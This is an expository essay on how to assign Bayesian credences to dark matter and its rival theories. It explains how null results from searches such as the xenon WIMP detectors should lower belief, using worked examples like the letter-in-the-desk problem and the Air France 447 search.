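# Assigning credences to rival physical theories after decades without confirmation: dark matter and its alternatives

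## The missing mass and how credences work

Physicists propose dark matter, unseen matter of unknown nature, to explain why galaxies, galaxy clusters and the universe as a whole appear to have more mass than telescopes find. It is the leading explanation, but a different law of gravity could produce some of the same effects. Decades of searching have not confirmed any particular explanation. How much belief each one deserves depends partly on physics and partly on how to weigh evidence. Philosophers and statisticians have a theory of weighing evidence that starts from degrees of belief that obey the rules of probability.

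### The discrepancy

The most intuitive evidence comes from spiral galaxies. In Newtonian gravity, a star on a circular orbit at distance r from the centre moves at speed v = √(GM/r), where G is Newton's constant and M is the mass inside the orbit. Most of a spiral galaxy's visible mass lies in its bright inner part, so beyond it M should stop growing and speeds should drop, with a star four times as far out moving half as fast. In 1970 the astronomers Vera Rubin and Kent Ford measured the speeds of about 70 hydrogen clouds in the Andromeda galaxy and found them roughly constant out to 22 kiloparsecs, or about 72,000 light-years. Hundreds of other spiral galaxies have similarly flat rotation curves. For v to stay constant, M must grow in proportion to r, well beyond the visible stars. Cirelli, Strumia and Zupan (2024), in *Dark Matter*, put the ratio of unseen to visible mass at around 10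 for a galaxy like Andromeda and at 100 or more for dwarf galaxies.

Fritz Zwicky had met the same problem on a larger scale in 1933, when he studied the Coma cluster, a collection of galaxies held together by gravity. The faster the galaxies in a cluster move, the more mass it takes to keep them from escaping. In a simplified cluster of radius R whose galaxies move at speed v, the total mass is 2Rv²/G. The mass Zwicky inferred for Coma exceeded the mass he could see. Since the 1980s astronomers have had a better method, which uses the X-rays from the hot gas between the galaxies. The gas reaches about 100 million degrees, and the cluster's gravity must be strong enough to hold it.

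Gravitational lensing gives a check that does not depend on how fast anything moves. All mass bends light, whether or not the mass shines, and more mass bends it more, so distorted images of distant galaxies reveal how much matter lies in front of them. The best-known case is the Bullet Cluster, a pair of clusters that have collided. Hot gas makes up most of the ordinary matter there, but *Dark Matter in the Galaxy* (2026), a review of stellar streams, notes that lensing places most of the mass elsewhere.

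The most precise but least direct evidence comes from the cosmic microwave background, which is light left over from the early universe. Its temperature varies slightly across the sky, in a pattern that depends on how much ordinary matter and dark matter the early universe contained. Fits to this pattern imply that dark matter makes up 26.4% of the present universe's total content, with an uncertainty of about 0.3 percentage points, and ordinary matter 4.9%. Dark matter would then be about 84% of all matter. Despite this precision, physicists have not established what dark matter is.

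Baudis and Profumo (2025), in the Particle Data Group's review *Dark Matter*, add an argument from the growth of structure. When the background light was released, the density of ordinary matter varied from place to place by at most about one part in 100,000. Such variations grow in proportion to the size of the universe, which has expanded roughly a thousandfold since then. Ordinary matter on its own would therefore vary by only about 1% today, and there would be no galaxies. Matter that did not interact with the early radiation could have begun clumping sooner, and ordinary matter would later have fallen into the clumps.

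### The rival explanations

All of these inferences take general relativity, or its Newtonian approximation, as given. Either there is more matter than astronomers can see, or the law that converts motion and bent light into mass is wrong, or both. The main candidates are these:

- WIMPs (weakly interacting massive particles) would have masses from a few to a few thousand times that of the proton and would interact about as feebly as the weak nuclear force. A particle of that kind would have survived from the hot early universe in about the right quantity, which helped to make WIMPs the leading candidate for decades.
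- Axions are very light particles that would also explain why the strong nuclear force does not distinguish matter from mirror-image antimatter. In large numbers they would behave more like a wave than like a swarm of particles.
- Other unseen particles or objects include sterile neutrinos, which would feel the weak force only by mixing with ordinary neutrinos, and dark photons, which would be relatives of the photon with mass. They also include primordial black holes, which would have formed when dense regions collapsed soon after the Big Bang.
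- Modified gravity covers theories that change the law of gravity or of motion. The best known is MOND, Mordehai Milgrom's 1983 proposal that Newtonian dynamics fails below a critical acceleration, such as stars experience at the edges of galaxies.
- Mixtures would combine several kinds of dark matter, or dark matter with a change to gravity.
- The catch-all hypothesis is that none of the theories on the list is right.

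Each entry except the last is a family of theories. Baudis and Profumo report limits that allow dark matter constituents as light as 10⁻²² electronvolts and as heavy as about five Suns, a span of almost ninety powers of ten. A theory's parameter space is the range of masses, interaction strengths and other values that it leaves open.

In this field, "no confirmation" means that no one has detected a non-gravitational effect of dark matter, such as a collision in a detector or a new particle at a collider. The gravitational evidence is plentiful, and no proposal for modified gravity yet accounts for all of it. The 2026 *Lecture Notes* on axion-like particles state that all the established evidence is gravitational. With that evidence alone, physicists can map where the extra mass would be but cannot tell a WIMP from an axion.

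Allzén (2024), in *Dark Matter*, describes how dark matter research adopted the standards of particle physics in the 1980s, including the five-sigma rule. Under that rule, an excess counts as a discovery only if background alone would produce one at least that large no more than about once in 3.5 million tries. Several experiments have seen signals that looked like dark matter at first but turned out to be background. The unexplained 2026 event in LUX-ZEPLIN, a liquid xenon detector, is not an established detection. Most searches have had null results, meaning they found nothing beyond the expected background.

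### Credence and Bayes' theorem

A credence is a degree of belief between 0 and 1 that obeys the rules of probability. Someone who is 80% confident that it will rain has a credence of 0.8 in rain. These rules require credences in a set of possibilities to sum to 1 if exactly one of the possibilities is true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayesian Epistemology* illustrates the reason with bets. Suppose a person has a credence of 0.75 in a claim and 0.30 in its denial, and so pays $75 for a ticket worth $100 if the claim is true and $30 for a ticket worth $100 if it is false. Exactly one ticket pays out, so the person spends $105 to receive $100.

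Evidence changes credences. The prior is the credence in a hypothesis before taking a given piece of evidence into account, and the posterior is the credence afterwards. The likelihood is the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true. It is easy to confuse the likelihood with the posterior, which is the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence. Bayes' theorem connects them. For a hypothesis H and evidence E,

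P(H | E) = P(E | H) × P(H) / P(E),

where the vertical bar means "given". P(E) is the overall probability of the evidence. If H is either true or false, it equals P(E | H) × P(H) + P(E | not-H) × P(not-H).

The philosopher James Joyce works an example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Bayes' Theorem*. In a certain population, 3% of people use heroin. A drug test gives a positive result for 95% of users and a negative result for 90% of non-users. Joe, picked at random from this population, tests positive. Out of 1,000 people like Joe, on average 28.5 of the 30 users and 97 of the 970 non-users test positive. The posterior, the probability that Joe uses heroin given his positive result, is therefore 28.5 / (28.5 + 97), or about 0.227. The result raises the credence more than sevenfold, but Joe still probably does not use heroin.

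The odds form of the theorem separates the two things that produced this answer. The odds of one hypothesis against another are the ratio of their probabilities, and

posterior odds = Bayes factor × prior odds.

The Bayes factor is the probability of the evidence under one hypothesis divided by its probability under the other. For Joe it is 0.95 / 0.10 = 9.5. The prior odds are 3 to 97, or about 0.031, so the posterior odds are about 0.29 to 1, which is again a probability of 0.227. If Joe tests positive on a second test whose errors are independent of the first's, another factor of 9.5 raises the odds to about 2.8 to 1 and the probability to 0.74. Because Bayes factors from independent pieces of evidence multiply, the odds form is convenient for a subject in which evidence has arrived over decades from many experiments.

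### Overlaps and gaps in the list

Joe either uses heroin or does not. Bayes' theorem requires a set of hypotheses like this one. They must exclude one another, so that no probability is counted twice, and together cover every possibility, so that the probabilities sum to 1.

The candidate explanations of the missing mass, as physicists usually state them, are not mutually exclusive. WIMPs, axions and primordial black holes could all exist. Strictly speaking, the missing mass is already known to be a mixture, because ordinary neutrinos have mass and, according to Baudis and Profumo, make up between 0.5% and 1.6% of the universe's non-baryonic matter (matter not made of protons and neutrons). The hypotheses can be made exclusive by wording them more carefully, for example as "WIMPs supply nearly all of the missing mass", "axions supply nearly all of it" and "two or more candidates each supply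 a substantial share". This requires someone to decide what counts as nearly all.

Modified gravity raises a more awkward problem, because some theories count as both modified gravity and dark matter. In the superfluid dark matter theory of Lasha Berezhiani and Justin Khoury, a new field behaves as matter in some conditions and, below a critical temperature, changes how ordinary matter moves as a modified law of gravity would. *Cartography of the space of theories* (2020) treats this field as fully matter and fully a modification of spacetime. Its companion paper, *Dark Matter = Modified Gravity?* (2020), argues more generally that relativistic and quantum theories have no clear-cut boundary between matter and modifications of spacetime. A hybrid theory can still be listed separately and given a credence that does not depend on its label. But the total credence in "dark matter" does depend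 on how the hybrids are labeled, so two people who agree about every individual theory can report different totals because they classify the hybrids differently.

The requirement to cover every possibility is harder to meet. An investigator can complete any list by adding the catch-all hypothesis, but then needs its likelihood to apply the theorem. Nobody can calculate how probable the pattern in the microwave background would be if some unformulated theory were true. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* concludes that in such cases investigators can usually judge a hypothesis only relative to the alternatives they have thought of so far.

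### Relative and absolute credence

Comparing two theories therefore requires only the Bayes factor and prior odds for that pair, while giving either theory an absolute credence requires taking all the other theories into account.

Suppose that after all the evidence theory A is four times as probable as theory B. If these are the only two possibilities, A has a credence of 0.8 and B has 0.2. If a physicist reserves 0.3 for other possibilities, A has 0.56 and B has 0.14. If the physicist reserves 0.9, A has 0.08 and B has 0.02, so A is very probably false even though it is still four times as probable as B.

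The comparison still limits the absolute credences to 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B, however much goes to other theories. Cosmologists who rank models this way know about these limits. *Bayesian model comparison in cosmology* (2015) states that its calculation assumes one of the listed models is true. *Analytic Methods for Cosmological Likelihoods* (2010) drops that assumption and treats each resulting probability as an upper limit, which any new model can only lower.

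If the data count heavily against a theory compared with one of its known rivals, its absolute credence must be low, and undiscovered theories cannot raise it. But a theory that beats every known rival does not necessarily deserve a high absolute credence, since a theory nobody has considered might do better still. A result that counts against modified gravity therefore raises the credence of dark matter relative to modified gravity, but may raise its absolute credence much less.

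### What the evidence fixes and what judgement supplies

Evidence and theory can come closer to fixing the likelihoods than any other part of the calculation. Two physicists who disagree about whether WIMPs exist can agree on how often a WIMP of a given mass and interaction strength would strike a given detector. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes’ Theorem* (2003), Joyce counts this as a main attraction of the theorem, because it lets people trace a dispute about what a result means to a disagreement about priors.

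For a theory with a large parameter space, the likelihood of a result depends on how probable each parameter value is taken to be. The likelihood of a null result under "dark matter is a WIMP" is an average over all the masses and interaction strengths a WIMP could have, and a physicist has to judge how much weight each deserves. Suppose a search would find any WIMP in the upper part of the range and miss all the rest. A physicist who put 90% of the probability in the upper part would give a null result a probability of 0.1, while a colleague who put 20% there would give it 0.8. Their likelihoods differ by a factor of eight even though they agree about what the detector can find. For this reason the 2015 cosmology paper counts two mathematically identical theories as different models if they assign different probabilities to their parameters.

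The prior odds depend more openly on judgement. A theory's simplicity, or whether somebody built it only to fit one set of data, can support a prior but seldom yields an exact number. Subjective Bayesians accept any coherent priors. Objective Bayesians want a further rule, usually that credence should be spread evenly unless there is a reason to do otherwise. For the missing mass, the result of that rule depends on how one lists the theories. Dark matter gets 0.5 if the list is "dark matter" and "modified gravity", but 0.8 if the list is WIMPs, axions, sterile neutrinos, primordial black holes and modified gravity.

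How much the priors matter depends on the size of the Bayes factors. An article on dark matter in The Conversation considers the extreme case in which the best versions of dark matter and modified gravity fit the evidence equally well. The Bayes factor is then 1, and the credences depend entirely on the priors. Most physicists would reject the premise, and Baudis and Profumo list the microwave background and merging clusters among the observations that modified gravity has trouble with. But priors can also matter when the fits are unequal. Suppose that, counting only these two theories, one person starts with odds of 10 to 1 for dark matter and another with 10 to 1 against. A Bayes factor of 1,000 in favour of dark matter takes them to 10,000 to 1 and 100 to 1, so both now have a credence above 0.99 in dark matter. A Bayes factor of 2 takes them only to 20 to 1 and 1 to 5, or credences of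 0.95 and 0.17.

Credences about the missing mass therefore depend largely on which Bayes factors are large enough to outweigh reasonable differences in the priors. The catch-all hypothesis has no calculable Bayes factor, so we have to judge both its prior and its likelihood. Decades of searches for WIMPs and axions have found nothing, and how strongly those null results count against each particle depends on how likely each search was to detect it if it exists.

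## What a failed search says about a hypothesis

Decades of null results can lower the credence in WIMPs and axions, despite the common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence. The saying comes from a quarrel among Victorian geologists about stray boulders in England. Most geologists thought glaciers had carried them. Henry Howorth thought Danish pirates had used them as anchors, and he objected that nobody had found the ridge of rubble that a glacier leaves at its front edge. The Extinct blog post *ancient plates and pirate anchors* traces the first use of the exact wording to Thomas Sheppard's 1895 reply to Howorth.

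Sheppard credited the phrase to another geologist, Dugald Bell. Yet two years later Bell himself argued from missing evidence that the sea had never covered the land in question, because it would have left traces all over the country and very few had turned up. His two positions are compatible, because a glacier might leave no ridge, or none that lasts, but a sea that covered a whole region would leave traces that are hard to miss.

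Taken literally, the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is false. Before a search, the credence in a hypothesis is the average of the credences that would follow from success and from failure, weighted by how probable each outcome is, so if success would raise the credence, failure must lower it. Strevens (2008), in *Objective Evidence and Absence*, calls the idea that an experiment that could confirm a hypothesis could also disconfirm it the "risk principle". The principle does not determine how large the drop is.

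### The rule for a null result

Let p be the prior and s the detection chance. If the hypothesis is true, the search finds nothing with probability 1 − s. If it is false, there is nothing to find, so a null result has a probability of 1. The overall probability of a null result is therefore p(1 − s) + (1 − p), or 1 − ps, and Bayes' theorem gives the posterior p′:

p′ = p(1 − s) / (1 − ps).

In the odds form of Bayes' theorem, a null result multiplies the odds of the hypothesis by 1 − s. Real detectors sometimes produce false signals. If these occur with probability f whether or not the hypothesis is true, and independently of any real signal, the probability of a null result is (1 − s)(1 − f) if the hypothesis is true and 1 − f if it is false. The factor 1 − f cancels in the ratio, so the Bayes factor is still 1 − s.

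For a given prior, s alone determines how far the credence falls. Starting from 0.8:

| Detection chance s | Credence after a null result |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 0.1 | 0.78 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 0.29 |
| 0.99 | 0.04 |
| 1 | 0 |

The length of a search affects the credence only through s, the chance of detection. Thirty years of searching with a detection chance of 0.1 would lower the credence from 0.8 to 0.78, while one week with a detection chance of 0.9 would lower it from 0.8 to 0.29. If a theory predicts an average of one event a year in a certain detector, at random times, three years of running give a 95% chance of at least one event. If the theory predicts one event every million years, three years give a chance of about 0.000003 and thirty years about 0.00003.

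Years in which nobody looks provide no evidence for or against a hypothesis. Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, gives the example of bear tracks around a cabin. If the owner never goes outside to look, the chance of seeing tracks is about zero whether or not a bear has visited, so not having seen any is no evidence either way.

It is also easy to mistake a search's chance of detecting something for the probability that the thing is absent when the search fails. Ecologists meet this problem when deciding whether a species has disappeared from a site. *Optimising monitoring efforts for secretive snakes* estimates a 0.33 chance of detecting snakes on one visit to a site that has them, and recommends seven visits for 95% confidence of absence. Seven independent visits give a detection chance of about 0.94. If the prior credence in snakes is 0.5, seven empty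 visits reduce it to 0.06, close to what the stated confidence suggests. If the prior is 0.8, they reduce it only to 0.20. *Optimizing occupancy surveys by maximizing detection probability* gives a formula that includes the prior. At 0.33 per visit, reducing the credence to 0.05 takes eight empty visits from a prior of 0.5 and eleven from a prior of 0.8.

### The letter in the desk

The detection chance is easiest to see when a search covers a known set of places one at a time, as in a problem from *The Ups and Downs of the Hope Function In a Fruitless Search* (Falk, Lipson and Konold, 1994). An assistant puts a letter in a desk 80% of the time and leaves it somewhere else 20% of the time. A letter in the desk is equally likely to be in any of its eight drawers. The owner opens the drawers one by one and would not overlook the letter.

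If the letter is in the desk, the chance of finding it in the first n drawers is n/8. After n empty drawers, the rule with p = 0.8 and s = n/8 gives a probability of (8 − n)/(10 − n) that the letter is in the desk. That probability is spread evenly over the 8 − n unopened drawers, so the chance that the letter is in the next one is 1/(10 − n).

| Empty drawers so far | Letter is in the desk | Letter is in the next drawer |
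|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.800 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.778 | 0.111 |
| 2 | 0.750 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.714 | 0.143 |
| 4 | 0.667 | 0.167 |
| 5 | 0.600 | 0.200 |
| 6 | 0.500 | 0.250 |
| 7 | 0.333 | 0.333 |
| 8 | 0 | – |

Falk and her colleagues call the two columns the long-term and short-term hope functions. To see why one falls while the other rises, imagine ten equally likely places, eight of them drawers in a desk and two elsewhere. Each starts with a probability of 0.1. When a drawer is empty, the remaining places share its probability equally. The next drawer becomes more likely, but so do the two places outside the desk, and the desk has one drawer fewer, so its total probability falls. After seven empty drawers, three equally likely places remain, and only one is in the desk.

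The owner can therefore reasonably become less confident that the letter is in the desk but more hopeful about the next drawer. Similarly, physicists who have ruled out part of a theory's parameter space should believe the theory less, even though the next experiment may have a better chance of success than the last one had.

That better chance depends on the drawers being equally likely. Suppose the first drawer has a probability of 0.4 and the other seven share another 0.4. If the first is empty, the probability that the letter is in the desk falls from 0.8 to 0.67, as it does after four empty drawers in the original problem. But the chance for the next drawer is now only 0.095, much lower than the first drawer's 0.4. Physicists who search the most promising part of a parameter space first should expect something similar.

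A failed search cannot lower a prior of 1. In a Sherlock Holmes story that Falk and her colleagues discuss, Holmes is sure that one of six plaster busts contains a pearl. Each empty bust leaves him just as sure and raises the probability that the next one contains the pearl, which reaches 1 at the last bust.

Falk and her colleagues gave versions of the desk problem and a similar problem about a late-night bus to 36 psychology undergraduates and 25 high school students. Some versions asked for numbers after one, four and seven empty drawers, and others asked only whether the probability had gone up or down. Of the 61 subjects, 35 had the long-term probability falling and 27 had the short-term probability rising, but only 12 got both directions right, and nobody gave a correct set of numbers.

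Two mistakes account for 81 of the 122 answer sheets. In 43 of them, the subject kept the probability that the letter was in the desk at 80%, however many drawers had been empty. In another 38, the subject kept the chance for each unopened drawer at 10%, so the probability for the desk fell by ten percentage points with each empty drawer, to 70%, 40% and 10% at the three stages. The correct figures are 78%, 67% and 33%. Falk and her colleagues think that many subjects saw the probability as a fixed property of the desk, like its colour, rather than a measure of what the searcher knows. Some subjects also seem to have applied a lesson from statistics classes, that past coin tosses don't affect the next one, to a situation where earlier failures do carry information.

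Physicists can make both mistakes. Keeping the figure at 80% ignores null results. Subtracting a fixed amount each time exaggerates them, because it doesn't redistribute the lost probability among the remaining possibilities. Suppose a physicist gives a theory a credence of 0.8, then rules out seven-eighths of its equally likely parameter values. Cutting the credence to 0.1 would be the second mistake, since the correct value is 0.33.

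Another student, not among the 61, solved both problems by counting two imaginary places outside the desk. This gave Falk and her colleagues the idea for an easier version, in which the letter is certainly in one of ten drawers but two are locked. In one survey, 18 of 54 people solved it. In another, of 109 people, 44% gave the right long-term figures and 67% the right short-term ones. None of these 163 people then solved the bus problem, although it has the same structure.

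### Imperfect and repeated searches

Most searches can miss a real effect. Suppose the prior for a hypothesis is 0.8 and a search has a 0.5 chance of detecting the effect if the hypothesis is true. The odds start at 4 to 1, and a null result halves them to 2 to 1, a credence of 0.67. A second, independent search with the same detection chance and another null result lowers the credence to 0.5, and a third would lower it to 0.33.

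Here "independent" means that, if the hypothesis is true, the failure of one search does not change the chance that the next will succeed. The correct factor for the second search is the probability that it fails given that the hypothesis is true and the first search failed. This may differ greatly from the second search's overall chance of failing.

If a particle exists, it has a single unknown mass that is equally likely to lie in either half of a given range. Two experiments are each certain to detect it in one half and cannot detect it in the other, so each has a 0.5 chance of detecting it if it exists. With a starting credence of 0.8, the first null result lowers the credence to 0.67. If both experiments cover the same half, the second null result leaves it at 0.67. If they cover opposite halves, the second null result rules the particle out. Treating the searches as independent would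 give 0.5, which is wrong in both cases.

Falk and her colleagues also describe a professor who forgets which drawers she has already opened and so picks one at random each time. After seven empty tries, the probability that the letter is in her desk is still 0.61, whereas it would be 0.33 if she had opened seven different drawers. The forgetful professor's chance of finding the letter on the next try has also fallen, from 0.10 to 0.08. For the same reason, counting experiments overstates how much physicists have learned if many of them examined the same masses and interaction strengths.

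### Searches that share a mistaken assumption

Searches of different places can also fail together if they all rely on the same false assumption. This happened in the search for Air France Flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic on June 1, 2009. Each of its two flight recorders had a beacon designed to emit sound under water. Two ships listened along the intended flight path for 31 days and heard nothing.

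Stone, Keller and colleagues (2014), in *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447*, explain how they later used this silence to help map where the wreck might be. They estimated that the sensors had a 0.9 chance of picking up a working beacon within range, and that a beacon had a 0.8 chance of surviving the crash. If the two beacons survived or failed independently, the ships had a 0.92 chance of detecting at least one. If the beacons were mounted so close together that they would survive or fail together, the chance was 0.72. Stone and colleagues gave the second case three times the weight of the first, which made the overall chance 0.77. They therefore multiplied the probability of every location within range by 0.23 and rescaled the whole map so that the probabilities summed to 1.

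The wreck lay inside the area the ships had covered. The evidence suggests that both beacons had failed. French investigators recovered one of them, and it gave no signal even with a fully charged battery. Stone and colleagues already doubted the beacons, so they had also drawn a second map that assumed neither had worked. The wreck's position has a high probability on that map. Searchers found the wreck in April 2011, after one week of looking near the centre of the search area.

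Stone and colleagues later concluded that they should have calculated the wreck's location and the condition of the beacons together. *Response to Discussion by A. H. Welsh on the AF 447 Paper* (2014) explains that this would have allowed for both dead beacons and working beacons that the ships missed. If the beacons could only survive or fail together, the prior chance that they were dead was 0.2, and the chance that they worked but the ships missed them was 0.08. Given a wreck within range and no signal, the probability that they were dead would have been 0.2/0.28, or about 0.71.

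Stone and colleagues used a more cautious method for the surface search. Aircraft and ships found no debris for almost six days, although the model suggested they probably should have. The team judged there was a 0.7 chance that the search had been ineffective for reasons unknown to them, so its failure could not multiply the probability of any location by less than 0.7.

The same method applies to a series of searches. Let c be the probability that, even though the hypothesis is true, some shared assumption is wrong and none of the searches could have worked. If the assumption is right, suppose that there are k independent searches, each with detection chance s. The probability that all of them fail if the hypothesis is true is

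c + (1 − c)(1 − s)ᵏ.

If the hypothesis is true, the probability that every search fails cannot fall below c, the probability that an assumption shared by the searches is wrong, however many searches there are. Suppose the prior is 0.8 and each of ten searches has a probability s = 0.5 of detecting the effect if the hypothesis and the shared assumption are both right. If c is 0, ten null results lower the credence to 0.004. If c is 0.1, they lower it to 0.29, and a thousand more searches of the same kind would barely lower it further. Anyone who still believed the hypothesis would then have to think the shared assumption was almost certainly wrong.

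Gunn, Chapeau-Blondeau and colleagues (2016) show in *Too good to be true* that a shared fault can cause further positive results to make a hypothesis less probable. They imagine a witness line-up in which the suspect is equally likely to be guilty or innocent. In 1% of line-ups, some bias leads each witness to pick the suspect 90% of the time, guilty or not. Even if every witness picks the suspect, the probability of guilt never reaches 95%, and beyond a certain number each additional witness lowers it, because such complete agreement suggests a biased line-up. Null results do not cause this reversal. If the hypothesis is false, searches find nothing whether or not they work, so further failures can only lower the credence or leave it unchanged.

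### How much agreement there can be about absent evidence

The philosopher Elliott Sober examined the saying "absence of evidence is not evidence of absence" in a 2009 article about fossils. He started from the law of likelihood, which measures the strength of evidence by the Bayes factor. Finding a fossil intermediate between two living species favours the hypothesis that they share an ancestor, so failing to find one must favour separate ancestry. Sober concluded that the saying is false as stated. People who use it are best understood as meaning that absent evidence is often very weak evidence of absence.

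A successful search can be much stronger evidence than a failed one. Suppose an intermediate form certainly existed if two species share an ancestor, and had a 0.2 chance of existing if they do not. If the form existed, an expedition has a 0.01 chance of finding a fossil of it. Finding one multiplies the odds of common ancestry by 5, and failing to find one multiplies them by about 0.992.

In *Fossils, Fishnets, Fine-tuning…and Flaws in Elliott Sober's Defense of Common Ancestry*, Nunley accepts common ancestry but argues that Sober does not address the most serious challenge from the fossil record, particularly the challenge to gradual change. Weak evidence can accumulate, which is a difficulty for Sober's reading. A hundred independent failures with a Bayes factor of 0.99 each would together multiply the odds by about 0.37. But the failures may not be independent, since the conditions that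 destroyed one fossil may have destroyed many others.

Stephens reaches the same conclusion as Sober by a different route, setting out when absent evidence lowers a credence. The prior must be below 1, and the evidence sought must be more probable if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. The person must also take into account everything else they know. For example, someone who finds no bear tracks while staying with a friend who always covers them up has learned nothing about whether bears are nearby. Stephens adds that the argument shows only that the credence should fall, and that other evidence may still support the hypothesis. He accepts in one sense the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, since having no evidence for a claim differs from having evidence against it.

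Strevens argues instead that absent evidence is typically not *objective* evidence of absence. By objective he means, roughly, that scientists agree about the likelihoods or at least about their ratio. In the fossil example, a find multiplies the odds by 5 whether the expedition's chance of finding an existing form is 0.01 or 0.9, because that chance appears in both likelihoods and cancels. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.992 in the first case and by 0.12 in the second. Scientists who disagree about how easily such animals fossilize can therefore agree about how much a find should change the odds and still disagree greatly about how much a failure should.

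Strevens offers this as an interpretation of the saying but does not endorse it. The interpretation implies that no amount of fruitless searching is scientific evidence against a thing's existence unless the search has covered every possibility, which he calls a "rather extreme doctrine".

The problem may be less severe than this, partly because scientists can investigate the detection chance separately. For example, geologists disagree about when plate tectonics began, partly because blueschist is missing from the rock record before about a billion years ago. Many of them think this rock forms only where one plate slides beneath another. Some conclude that plates were not moving in the modern way before then, while others suggest that erosion or a hotter Earth destroyed the rock. Studies of how well blueschist survives can help settle which view is right.

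Scientists also do not need to agree on the exact chance that a search would detect a particle if the hypothesis were true. If two physicists put that chance at 0.9 and 0.99, their Bayes factors differ tenfold, but after a failed search both must cut the odds of the hypothesis to a tenth or less of their previous value. If both started with a credence of 0.8, neither can end above 0.29. If they instead put the chance at 0.01 and 0.99, the first physicist stays at almost 0.8 while the second drops to 0.04. Physicists who weight a WIMP's parameter space differently can disagree in this way.

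## How much the particle searches lower the credence in dark matter

The chance that a search would have found a WIMP by now depends mostly on how strongly WIMPs interact with ordinary matter. The WIMP hypothesis does not specify that strength, but it does specify how readily WIMPs destroy one another. In the hot early universe they would have annihilated in pairs until space had expanded so much that the survivors rarely met, so faster annihilation would have left fewer WIMPs. Bertone (2010), in *The moment of truth for WIMP Dark Matter*, puts the rate that leaves the measured amount of dark matter at about 3 × 10⁻²⁶ cm³ per second, which is typical of the weak nuclear force. Arcadi, Dutra and colleagues (2017), in *The Waning of the WIMP*, explain that this match impressed physicists because they already had separate reasons to expect new particles at about the energies associated with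 that force.

The annihilation rate does not by itself determine how often a WIMP bounces off an atomic nucleus. Particular models relate the two in different ways, so experimenters have to search a very wide range of possible rates for such collisions.

### How an empty detector becomes a limit

The most sensitive searches look for nuclei that recoil when WIMPs hit them in several tonnes of liquid xenon, deep underground. *WIMP Dark Matter Search using a 3.1 Tonne-Year Exposure of the XENONnT* (Aprile, Aalbers and colleagues, 2025) describes one such detector. A collision in the xenon makes a flash of light and frees electrons. An electric field pulls the electrons up into a layer of xenon gas, where they make a second flash. The delay between the flashes gives the collision's depth, and the pattern of light at the top gives its horizontal position, so the team can discard events near the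 walls. Radiation from most radioactive decays strikes electrons rather than nuclei, and these events have a larger second flash relative to the first than nuclear recoils do. To avoid bias, the team kept new data from the region where WIMP events would appear hidden until it had fixed its analysis.

To calculate how many collisions WIMPs would cause in a detector, Kahlhoefer, von Krosigk and colleagues (2026), in *Hunting dark matter*, multiply the flow of WIMPs by the number of nuclei in the detector and by the cross-section, which is the target area that a nucleus presents to a WIMP. Physicists usually quote the cross-section for a single proton or neutron. By convention, they take the density of dark matter near the Sun to be 0.3 GeV per cubic centimetre, where 1 GeV is slightly more than the mass of a proton. If WIMPs have a mass of 40 GeV, every litre contains seven or eight of them.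 At a speed of about 300 kilometres per second, about 225,000 cross each square centimetre every second.

In the simplest kind of collision, called spin-independent, a WIMP interacts with all the protons and neutrons of a nucleus together. For a 40 GeV WIMP, this makes the cross-section of a xenon nucleus roughly 20 million times that of a single proton. Even so, if the cross-section for one proton were 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ cm², WIMPs would hit a nucleus in 4.2 tonnes of xenon only five or six times a year, and the detector would miss some of these collisions. XENONnT, for example, registers at most about three-quarters of nuclear recoils, and fewer than a tenth of those below 3.8 keV (a keV is a millionth of a GeV).

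Suppose a WIMP with a certain mass and cross-section would produce N events on average, and there is no background. The probability of seeing no events is e⁻ᴺ, which is 0.10 for N = 2.3. A team that sees nothing therefore excludes, at 90% confidence, every cross-section that would have produced 2.3 events or more on average. Repeating the calculation for each mass gives a curve, and the search excludes the cross-sections above it. Real detectors have background events, so the teams model the background and the WIMP signal and calculate the largest signal consistent with the data.

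The limit is strongest for WIMP masses of around 30 or 40 GeV. Lighter WIMPs transfer little energy to a heavy nucleus. A 5 GeV WIMP could give a xenon nucleus at most about 3 keV, too little for XENONnT's standard search. Heavier WIMPs transfer enough energy, but there are fewer of them because the total mass density is fixed, so above about 100 GeV the limit weakens roughly in proportion to the mass.

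Each limit also depends on assumptions about the dark matter around the Earth. According to Kahlhoefer and colleagues, different methods give local densities between 0.3 and 0.6 GeV per cubic centimetre, and the higher value would make every limit twice as strong. If WIMPs were only 1% of the dark matter, every limit would be a hundred times weaker. A detector deep underground also cannot find WIMPs that interact strongly enough for the rock above to stop them.

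### The current limits and the neutrino background

LUX-ZEPLIN (LZ) in South Dakota, XENONnT in Italy and PandaX-4T in China have the strongest limits on spin-independent collisions of WIMPs heavier than about 9 GeV. LZ's figures are from *Dark Matter Search Results from 4.2 Tonne−Years of Exposure* (2025), XENONnT's from Aprile and colleagues, and PandaX-4T's from *Dark Matter Search Results from 1.54 Tonne·Year Exposure of PandaX-4T* (2024). A tonne-year is one tonne of xenon watched for one year.

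| Detector | Exposure (tonne-years) | Strongest limit (cm²) | WIMP mass at that limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| LZ | 4.2 | 2.2 × 10⁻⁴⁸ | 40 GeV |
| XENONnT | 3.1 | 1.7 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 30 GeV |
| PandaX-4T | 1.54 | 1.6 × 10⁻⁴⁷ | 40 GeV |

LZ's limit was partly lucky, because a typical run with no WIMPs would be expected to give a weaker limit of about 5.1 × 10⁻⁴⁸ cm². Eriksen (2025) reported for LZ at a conference that the best fit to the data contained no WIMPs at any mass from 9 GeV to 10,000 GeV. Eriksen also reported that the team had capped the limit at one standard deviation below the typical value, a convention that stops a low background count from producing an unrealistically strong limit.

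Newer searches have looked for WIMPs outside the usual mass and energy range. *Light Dark Matter Search with 7.8 Tonne-Year of Ionization-Only Data in XENONnT* (2026) uses only the second flash, so it can look for weaker recoils. Pierre (2026) reported that this search found no excess and set the strongest limit yet on WIMPs of about 5 GeV. LZ has extended its search to more energetic recoils, and LZ (2026) reported that the unexplained event, at about 248 keV, came from this search.

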